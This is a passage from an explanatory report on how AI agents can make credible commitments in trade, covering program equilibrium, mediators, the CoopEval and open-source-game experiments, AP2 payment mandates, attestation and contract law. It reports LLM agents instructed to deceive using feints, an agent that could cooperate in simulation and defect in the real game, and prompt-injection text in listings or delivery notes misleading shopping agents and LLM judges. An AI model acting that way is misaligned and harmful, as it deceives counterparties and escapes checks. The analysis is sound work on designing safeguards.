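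Partial cooperation doesn't pay either. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability *p*. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the other player's average payoff is

1 + 2q − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with *p* and reaches 2 when *p* is 1. The best reply is to cooperate every time.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. A chain of simulations resembles a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so 1 − ε corresponds to the continuation probability δ. A smaller ε reduces the loss to defectors but makes the chain longer. With ε at 0.01, the loss is 0.01 and each decision takes an average of 100 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the method's weaknesses.

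Simulation also works only if a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation or the real game. In Tennenholtz's setting it can't, because it receives the same information in both. An agent with access to a clock or the internet might be able to tell. It could then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

The three programs compare as follows:

| Payoff of the program against... | Identical text | Proof search | ε-grounded |
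|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A copy with an added comment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A program that always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 − ε |
| A program that always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows that the two sturdier programs do not exploit a partner that cooperates with everyone, though they could. A podcast interview with Oesterheld, AXRP's *49* (2026), covers ways to avoid this. Failing to exploit such partners is hardly a defect in agents that trade, unless a principal wants its agent to take advantage of naive partners.

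*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the two more robust programs, the ε-grounded one and the proof-searching one, also cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. Two developers who had chosen different methods would therefore not need to settle on one.

With more than two programs, the simulations may never end. If each of three ε-grounded programs runs both of the others, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Each program runs the others only at shallower levels, so the simulations must eventually stop. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation can't reach every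 outcome that programs using Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

### Too many possible agreements

Like repeated games, program games have a folk theorem. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1.

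For example, suppose both programs check for an exact text and defect if they don't find it. If they find it, A's program always cooperates, while B's cooperates half the time. A averages 1 and B averages 2.5. A can't do better with any other program, because B's would then defect, so this unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium.

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result for conditional commitments in general. With suitable commitment devices, two players can reach any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing.

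Conditional commitments don't have to be programs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a legal contract, which each side commits to honour on condition that the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every seller makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so each does best by charging the monopoly price.

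Neither theorem identifies which equilibrium the players will reach. If A submits a program written for equal cooperation and B submits one written for the lopsided arrangement, neither program's text matches what the other checks for, and both players get 1. A player can also use its choice of program to demand a larger share, as it can with other kinds of commitment.

### When the agent is a neural network

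These methods assume that reading a program reveals something about its behaviour. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them whether it will deliver a batch of parts. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation doesn't require understanding the network, but the other side would need a copy of the model and all its inputs, which few firms would give to a trading partner.

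A model can instead write a short program to act for it. In the parts trade, the supplier's program might release the batch to the carrier once the buyer's payment of 60 arrives. The buyer reads the program and pays. The condition is not circular, because it depends on the buyer's payment rather than on a commitment by the buyer. Only the supplier needs a readable program, since the buyer pays first.

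Letting the buyer read the supplier's program commits the program but not the model that wrote it. If the model can still phone the warehouse and cancel the shipment, the buyer has learned little by reading the code. The program must have sole control over the shipment, and the buyer also needs proof, through third-party checks, that the program it read is the one running. The commitment also ends with the trade, because the model can write a different program for the next one.

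### Language models that write and read programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use readable programs. They first gave the models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it relied little on what the names meant. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

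An error rate of about one in eight is high for a buyer that stands to lose 60. The test may also have been easier than real trade, because people wrote most such strategies to play well, while a dishonest supplier would try to hide the line of code that lets it keep the money. However, o4-mini is an old model by late 2026, and newer ones probably read code better.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. In every stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. A program could read its opponent's code while playing, and an agent could study the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a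 coin of their colour.

The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints (programs designed mainly to mislead), but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the record of earlier moves. The agents still responded to each other's code when writing new programs. After the first stage, a GPT-4o judge classified only 9.9% of their responses as independent of the opponent's previous program.

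The programs in the experiment had ten rounds in which to reward and punish each other, so ordinary repetition could explain the cooperation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about program equilibrium in a single trade, where an agent would have no record of earlier rounds to use.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the types of agent that earned more became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depended on the starting mix, and a population of either honest or deceptive agents could be stable, so readable code did not by itself eliminate deception. All the agents used the same underlying model, so the results may not carry over to a market where agents use different models.

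### Handing the decision to a mediator

Players don't need to read each other's code if they both trust a third party. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied this arrangement in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). The third party, called a mediator, publishes a rule in advance. Each player then either acts for itself or delegates its action to the mediator. The mediator sees who has delegated and acts for them according to its rule. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and it does not pay or fine anyone.

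A good rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player that delegates alone. This adds a row and a column to the game:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B acts for itself, A gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting, but if B delegates, A gets 2 from delegating and only 1 from defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than defecting. The circularity disappears because the mediator acts only after learning who has delegated.

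Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player that expects the other to defect does equally well by defecting or delegating. But even a small chance that the other will delegate makes delegating the better choice.

In the parts trade, the buyer could give the mediator 60 and the supplier could give it control of the batch. If both delegate, the mediator makes the exchange, and the buyer earns 40 and the supplier earns 20. If only one delegates, the mediator returns what it received. The buyer therefore can't lose money by delegating, but it can miss a profitable trade. If the supplier is honest but refuses to delegate, the buyer would earn 40 by paying it directly and nothing by delegating. The mediator can't make that payment only to honest suppliers, because it has no information about what a supplier that hasn't delegated will do.

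### Comparing four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators with repeated dealing, reputation and contracts. They used four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** two players, with the payoffs used in this section.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they match, each gets that number. Otherwise both start from the lower number, and the player that named it gains 2 while the other loses 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads all the way down to 2.
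- **Trust Game:** one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, without seeing each other's choice. If the first invests, the second gets 10 by sharing and 20 by keeping everything. This is the closest of the four to the parts trade.
- **Public Goods:** the shared-pool game described earlier, here with three players who each either contribute or don't.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. They tried every combination of models in each game three times, except under reputation, where partners had to change. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

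Under repetition, the same agents kept meeting, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. In one of the two versions, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

For mediation and contracts, the agents designed the terms themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating players. Each contract proposal listed, for every action, a payment to or from the other players. The agents then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator, or whether to sign the winning contract. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.

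The table puts the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
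| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because they were far ahead in Public Goods. In the Trust Game, repetition beat both contracts and mediation. One likely reason is that a contract needs much larger payments there. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player up to 10 in the Trust Game, compared with 1 or less in the other three games. Except for Claude's, only half to two-thirds of the models' Trust Game contracts made cooperation a stable outcome.

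For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and simulated 1,000 steps in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was disappeared, because cooperative models such as GPT-4o became less common. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost universal. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation, because the models' partners kept changing under that mechanism.

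This is good news only if principals switch to the models that bargain best. A firm may keep a weak negotiator because it is cheap or already part of its software. Where firms do this, the figures for the mixed population are the better guide.

### Why the mechanisms did not work equally well

Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has an equilibrium and some other outcome that every player prefers to it, each of the four mechanisms can sustain the better outcome in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do this only if the game is likely enough to continue. Reputation also needs the longer record, because the simpler version supports only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

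The proofs all use the same idea. Each player does its part in the better outcome, and if any player deviates, they all go back to the old equilibrium. A mediator applies this rule within a single round by choosing the better outcome only if all the players delegate. In the contract version, each player that does its part collects a large payment from every other player. If they all do their part, the payments cancel out.

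The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. Under repetition and reputation, each agent has to guess which equilibrium the others expect. Many guessed badly in the first round under reputation, before anyone had a record. Models other than Gemini failed to cooperate 50% to 100% of the time in that round in Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma.

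Models also made poor use of the records they saw. Under reputation, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, though some of those partners may have been punishing someone else. The longer record could have shown such punishment, but it made results worse. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to rise when the continuation probability was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

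Mediation and contracts make it easier for agents to decide how to act, because the winning proposal specifies what will happen. The group needs only one good design, and voting helps the agents find it. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In Public Goods, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. Mediators for Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma were more often badly designed.

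Mediation did worse than contracts in the mixed population because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". Once selection had removed such players, the two mechanisms did equally well.

One side can also get a bad deal even when the average is high. With contracts in Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everybody does. The figures varied widely between runs, so a few games may account for much of the gap. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts.

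Contracts succeeded in CoopEval, but the points contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* barely changed how often models kept their promises. Those contracts paid out if a player reached its goal, many moves later, whether or not it had kept its promises. CoopEval's contracts attached a payment to each action, and the agents saw the amounts just before choosing. The researchers' software also made the payments and carried out the mediator's rule, so CoopEval's agents could rely on both.

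## How a third party can check a commitment

Outside an experiment such as CoopEval, agents need evidence that a commitment is genuine, because the party that made it has a reason to call it genuine even if it isn't.

A buyer agent that relies on a supplier agent's promise needs confirmation that the supplier agent had authority to make it, that the program now running is the one the supplier committed to, and that the parts arrived.

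| What to check | Evidence | Who inspects it | Result | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The firm's signed mandate | The buyer's software or a payment company | The firm allowed this agent to make this deal | That the firm guards its signing key, and that nobody manipulated the agent |
| The program | A signed report from the processor | The buyer or a checking service | This exact software is running on a genuine chip | The chip maker, and that the software controls the shipment |
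| The act | Delivery scans, sensor readings, test results | An inspector, a program or a language model | The supplier did or did not perform | Whoever produced the readings |

A supplier can pass the first two checks and still send an empty box.

### Whether the agent had authority

A firm that signs documents digitally keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone with the published key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the exact text of a document, because changing a single character makes the signature invalid.

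Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, uses such signatures to show that an agent may spend its user's money. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases that the user does not watch. In the parts trade, it would involve these steps:

1. The buyer agent drafts an open mandate to buy one batch for at most 60 by Friday. A manager reads it on a screen that no language model controls, and signs. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
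2. The agent chooses a supplier, which signs an order with the contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for the order and its payment. They include a hash of the order, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text does.
4. The supplier checks the signatures, the hash and the limits that concern the order. The company that provides the payment details checks the limits on the payment.
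5. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to do all the checking and treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker. The supplier gets good evidence that the firm authorised the purchase. But the receipts record only that the supplier and the payment side accepted or rejected the mandates, so they don't show that anything arrived. The specification also doesn't cover how one shopping agent might pass its mandate to another.

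A valid signature doesn't show that the agent chose well. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an earlier version of AP2 in which each listing includes text that the merchant can write freely. The shopping agent ranks the listings and fills the cart from the top. A dishonest supplier could add text that misleads the agent into signing a valid mandate for the wrong parts.

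In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which malicious text changed a shopping agent's rankings and made it leak user data, even though the mandates were signed. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five system setups. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment was available. They did not measure how often these threats occur.

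An attacker can also try to reuse an old mandate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes extra checks during a transaction to prevent this, including a single-use number that ties the mandates to one purchase. Version 0.2 added its own defences. But a supplier that sees only its own order can't tell whether the agent has used the same open mandate elsewhere. A payment company that handles all the orders can more easily count how many times the mandate has been used.

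To settle disputes that arise months later, the parties need records that nobody can alter undetected. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it. If the supplier alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so the supplier has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will then see that it no longer matches the log. But the log can't prove that an entry was true when the supplier wrote it. The supplier could also keep two logs and show them to different buyers, who would find out only by comparing hashes.

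### Which program is running

If the supplier's short program releases the batch once payment arrives, the buyer can read the program and pay, provided that this program actually controls the release. Remote attestation is a way to check which software a distant machine is running.

The supplier loads the program into a protected part of a processor, where the machine's other software cannot read or change it. The buyer sends a fresh random number so that the supplier cannot answer with an old report. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it read.

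The report is reliable only if that key stays secret. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract it and sign reports for software that isn't running. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix did this to Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, in an attack they named TEE.fail. A supplier that keeps the machine in its own building has the access and a motive to forge reports, so the report is more trustworthy if the machine belongs to a data centre with no stake in the trade.

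The report also covers only what the processor measured. If the hash includes a language model but the supplier sends the model its instructions later, the buyer learns nothing about those instructions, which can strongly affect whether the model keeps a contract.

Even with the instructions included, the buyer would know exactly which model it faces but not what the model will do. Leskelä points out that scientists still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, although they have mapped all the connections. She considers a much more capable arbitrator that several AI systems would build together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. The arbitrator would judge whether each system meant to keep its commitments, but wouldn't punish anyone. It would have to grow as the other systems did, and might cost more than the extra trade was worth. An agent could also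 have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection, for example by arranging for someone to cancel the shipment.

Attestation is therefore most useful for a short program whose behaviour the buyer can work out from its text.

### Proving something without revealing it

Inspection can reveal information that a bargainer wants to keep private. If the buyer's mandate allows up to 90, a supplier that sees the mandate will ask for 90. A zero-knowledge proof would let the buyer show that its agent is authorized to pay 60 without revealing the ceiling.

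A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be right half the time, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be nearly certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

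Computer scientists can build zero-knowledge proofs for any calculation. A supplier could publish a hash of its program and then prove that a particular decision came from running that program, while keeping the code secret. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require the buyer to trust a chip maker.

The proofs have required a lot of computation. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that proofs for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, added 10 to 20 times the normal running time on an ordinary processor. Methods have improved since, but leading models have also become far larger.

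A proof also doesn't show that the data used in the calculation is accurate. If a supplier enters false stock figures, it can still prove that it did the calculation correctly, even though the answer is wrong.

Because proofs took substantial resources to produce, most of the systems that Sun and colleagues discuss monitored for cheating and penalised it afterwards. The researchers warn that this approach fails when a single breach can bring an unusually large gain, and mention a loss of $20 million. In the parts trade, a penalty set to outweigh a gain of 40 would do little to deter a supplier that had just received a prepayment of 6,000.

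### Whether the supplier did what it promised

Software can check many digital acts directly. It can confirm that a payment reached an account or that a file matches the hash in the contract. If a supplier promises access to a database, the buyer's agent can test it by logging in.

To verify a physical delivery, a program needs a report from outside, such as a carrier's scan or a reading from a scale. Programmers call the source an oracle. Smart contracts, which move money automatically, also depend on oracles. These reports can show that a box arrived and was heavy enough, but not that the parts inside work.

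The supplier may also try to bribe whoever confirms delivery. Sun and colleagues observe that an intermediary can take a bribe to misreport at no risk if no single agent can prove the misreport. Suppose a neutral account holds the buyer's 60 until an inspector confirms delivery. With a false report, the supplier earns 60 instead of 20, so it could offer the inspector up to 40. If two independent inspectors must both confirm, it can offer them only 20 each. But an honest supplier then goes unpaid if either inspector mistakenly fails to confirm.

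Quality is harder to check than delivery, because an inspector can usually test only some of the parts. Effort is even harder to check. If a supplier promised to do its best to deliver by Friday and the truck arrived on Monday, the supplier may have been lazy or a road may have been closed. The parties could make the supplier pay for any delay, but then it also pays for delays it couldn't prevent. They could instead count the hours it logs, but that gives it a reason to log more hours.

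When the terms leave room for judgement, a language model can read the contract and the record and decide whether the supplier complied. This is cheap and can cover terms that can't be written as code. But the judge reads text that the parties wrote, so a supplier could hide instructions in a delivery note, just as a merchant could in a listing. Researchers can also easily underestimate the judge's error rate if they check only the moves it approved, as in CT-Bench.

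Simpler automatic checks also make mistakes. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 negotiations with each of two models under each set of rules. Detection errors in the software that analyzed the conversations at first made the difference between the models in free-form negotiation look larger than it was. After the researchers corrected these errors, the models' success rates were about 97% and 93.3%.

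The same researchers built a layer that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other agent sees it. The layer made outcomes less variable. But checking whether a message follows the rules is easier than checking whether it is honest. In a separate auction, where bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, one model always bid that amount and the other did so only 3.3% of the time. Both models' bids were valid, and a checker can't distinguish the honest bids from the others without data on what the item is worth to each bidder.

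### Missed breaches and false accusations

A weaker check lowers *q* in the no-cheating condition, g ≤ q(B + δV). At δ = 0.8, the supplier's future business of 80 deters a gain of 40 without any penalty if the check catches at least half of all breaches. If it catches only a quarter, the contract needs a penalty of 80.

Checks can also accuse a supplier that delivered. Let *f* be the chance of this in any round, and suppose that an accused supplier pays the penalty and loses the relationship whether or not it is guilty. An honest supplier now expects 20 − fB + (1 − f)δV, and one that cheats expects 60 − qB + (1 − q)δV. Honesty pays when

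40 ≤ (q − f)(B + δV).

How well a penalty deters the supplier from dishonesty depends on how much more often the check accuses dishonest suppliers than honest ones. If it accused both equally often, no penalty would deter dishonesty.

False accusations also reduce V, because an honest supplier sometimes pays a fine and loses its customer. With δ = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, the penalty has to be 60. An honest supplier then pays an average of 6 per round in undeserved fines, and the relationship is worth 50 to it instead of 100.

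It would be better to forgive the supplier after it pays the fine. If the two keep trading after an accusation, the fine must rise to 100 to deter cheating, and the relationship is still worth 50 to the supplier. But they trade for five rounds on average instead of about 3.6, so the buyer gains more.

A larger fine can make up for an inaccurate check only up to a point. An honest supplier must lose an average of at least *gf*/(*q* − *f*) per round, however the parties divide the punishment between fines and lost business. In this example that is 10, half of its profit of 20. If *f* is more than a third of *q*, the loss exceeds the profit and an honest supplier won't trade, so the parties need a more accurate check or a higher price.

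If the penalty works, the supplier always delivers, and any accusation of non-delivery is false. The buyer may therefore want to waive the fine, but a supplier that expected a waiver would cheat. If the buyer keeps the fine, it may be tempted to invent accusations, so a third party should check whether the supplier delivered.

A check can also work better if it tolerates small faults. Suppose a careful supplier's batch of 100 parts contains one defect, a careless supplier's contains ten, and carelessness saves the supplier 10 in costs. An inspector tests 20 parts at random. If one defect counts as a breach, the inspector catches 90% of careless batches but also accuses the careful supplier 20% of the time. If a breach requires two defects, the inspector catches only 64% of careless batches but never accuses the careful supplier. When the parties keep trading after a fine, the more tolerant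 rule raises the fine needed to deter carelessness only from about 14 to 16.

### Whether a small error destroys commitment

The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even a tiny error in observing a commitment can remove all of its advantage. In his example, two firms choose how much to produce. The leader first chooses either a large output (S) or a normal one (C). The follower then either makes room for a large output (S) or does not (C). The table gives the leader's payoff first.

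| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, it answers S with S and C with C, so the leader chooses S and gets 5. If the follower sees nothing, the leader chooses C, which gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does, and both get 4.

Now suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1% of the time. If it is already certain what the leader will choose, it learns nothing from its observation, because it treats any sign of the other choice as an error. A follower certain of S therefore chooses S whatever it sees. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so S is not an equilibrium choice for the leader. If the follower is certain of C, the leader does best by choosing C. If neither player randomises, which economists call using pure strategies, the only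 equilibrium gives the leader 4.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on ruling out randomised choices. If the leader occasionally chooses C, the follower has a reason to pay attention to what it sees. With an error rate ε of 1%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. The follower always chooses S when it sees S, and chooses S about 49% of the time when it sees C. When the follower sees C, the leader is equally likely to have chosen C or S, so the follower is indifferent between its two choices.

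The leader averages 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 4.99 at a 1% error rate and about 4.88 at 10%. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that this equilibrium exists when the follower's observation is at least 75% accurate. At 99% accuracy, there are three equilibria: this one, Bagwell's, and another in which the leader rarely chooses S.

Experimental evidence favours the reply. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds, each time with a new opponent. With 1% errors, 13 of 20 leaders chose to commit in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% errors, the number who committed rose from 7 to 14.

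Agents that learn by trial and error could lose the benefit of a commitment even when nearly everyone can see it. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) compared several ways players might adjust their choices over time. Only one always led to an outcome near the committed one. The others could end with no commitment, and typically did.

A small cost of checking can reduce the value of commitment as much as a small error can. If the follower must pay to see the leader's choice, it won't pay when it is already sure what that choice is. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games the players then get the same payoffs as if nobody could observe the leader. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

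Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that these results hold only if the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. Followers are rarely so sure of a leader's preferences or good sense, so observing the leader is worth something to them and commitment keeps some value. This objection seems especially strong for language models, because their behaviour varies so much between models and games.

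The parts trade has the same problem. Suppose the supplier can bind itself to deliver, and the buyer's check of whether it has done so is wrong 1% of the time. A buyer that is certain the supplier has bound itself will pay even when the check fails, so the supplier can take the 60 without binding itself. The buyer can avoid this by using payment software that refuses every order that fails the check, whatever the buyer agent believes. The supplier then earns 19.8 on average if it binds itself and 0.6 if it doesn't. AP2's requirement that fixed code do the checking has the same effect.

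### Secret instructions

Even an accurate check is useless if a firm shows the other side different instructions from the ones its agent follows. Suppose the buyer's firm shows the supplier a mandate that limits the buying agent to a price of 50. The supplier would earn 10 at that price, so it should accept if it believes the limit. But the firm may have privately told its agent to pay up to 60 if the supplier refuses. A supplier that suspects this has no reason to believe the limit.

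Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract between a principal and its agent can't commit the principal if the other side can't see the contract and everyone knows that two conditions hold. The first is that some contract fully solves the usual problems of motivating the agent, and the second is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same as without a contract.

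Katz added that these conditions typically do not hold. Terms that a principal adopts only to motivate its agent or to share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a firm that worries about costly mistakes might cap what all its purchasing agents can spend. A supplier that knows firms have this worry could believe the cap without seeing any instructions.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that if all sides know the contracts that principals sign with their agents, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

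Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that publicly announcing a contract can commit a principal in some games even if the parties can secretly change it. Whether it does depends partly on how one agent's action changes what the other agent wants to do.

A signed mandate isn't enough to verify a commitment, because the firm can sign a second one with a higher limit. It is much easier to prove that an instruction exists than that it is the only one. A public log would help if the payment company refused any mandate that wasn't in it, because the supplier could then check the log for other mandates from the firm.

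Attestation can rule out secret instructions to a particular agent if the measured software contains all the agent's instructions and accepts no new ones. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an offer came from a program and instructions whose hash the firm published earlier, without revealing either. But neither tool prevents the firm from starting a second agent, or a manager from phoning the supplier to offer 60. For its limit of 50 to be believable, the firm must also show that no one can spend more than that on the batch. A payment company could enforce this without seeing any instructions if it controls all the money the firm could use and the firm cannot raise the limit before the deadline.

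## What makes a commitment binding: courts, deposits and controlled execution

Even if a buyer could prove that the supplier took its 60 and sent nothing, it would still need a way to make the supplier pay or to prevent the theft in the first place. Courts and deposits raise the penalty for a breach (*B* in the no-cheating condition), while escrow and controlled execution reduce the gain from a breach (*g*) or make the breach impossible. The table shows the supplier's payoffs in a single trade if everyone who has to respond to a breach does so correctly.

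| Device | Supplier delivers | Supplier sends nothing | What must happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | – |
| Court that awards the buyer 100 | 20 | −40 | The buyer sues and collects |
| Deposit of 50 | 20 | 10 | The holder pays the deposit to the buyer |
| Escrow of the 60 | 20 | 0 | The holder returns the 60 |
| Controlled execution | 20 | Impossible | – |

A supplier that faces a penalty can still breach, by mistake or on purpose, and a deliberate breach is sometimes useful. Suppose a hospital urgently needs the batch and offers 300 for it. A supplier that would owe damages of 100 can sell to the hospital and pay the buyer, which ends up with the same 40 it expected from the deal. If the supplier's software can release the batch only to the buyer, the supplier needs the buyer's consent to sell to the hospital.

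### Whom an agent's agreement binds

When two AI agents agree on a contract, it binds their principals. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts part of the act, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. Colorado's version, *Automated transaction* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, adds that the law that ordinarily applies to the contract determines its terms. These provisions establish that such a contract can be valid, but not who bears the loss if an agent makes a mistake.

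The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024, covers mistakes (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that has legal force only in countries that enact it. Article 7 always attributes a system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the action to whoever used the system for that purpose. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the parts trade, this person would normally be the firm rather than the AI company that built the model. The firm cannot disown an action just because the result was unexpected.

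Suppose a manager tells the buyer agent to pay no more than 60, and it agrees to 75. Under Article 7, the agreement counts as the firm's. Article 8, an optional rule, lets the firm escape the agreement if the firm could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the supplier knew or should have known that the firm did not expect it. A price of 75 for a batch worth 100 looks normal, so a supplier that hasn't seen the limit can hold the firm to that price. If the agent had agreed to 7,500, the supplier should have realised that something was wrong.

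The signed mandates described earlier would help the firm, because a supplier that had seen a limit of 60 could hardly claim that 75 looked normal. Article 8 should also stop a supplier from profiting from hidden text that tricks the buyer agent, since the supplier would know the firm did not expect the result. But the first condition may become harder to meet as firms learn how often language models exceed their limits.

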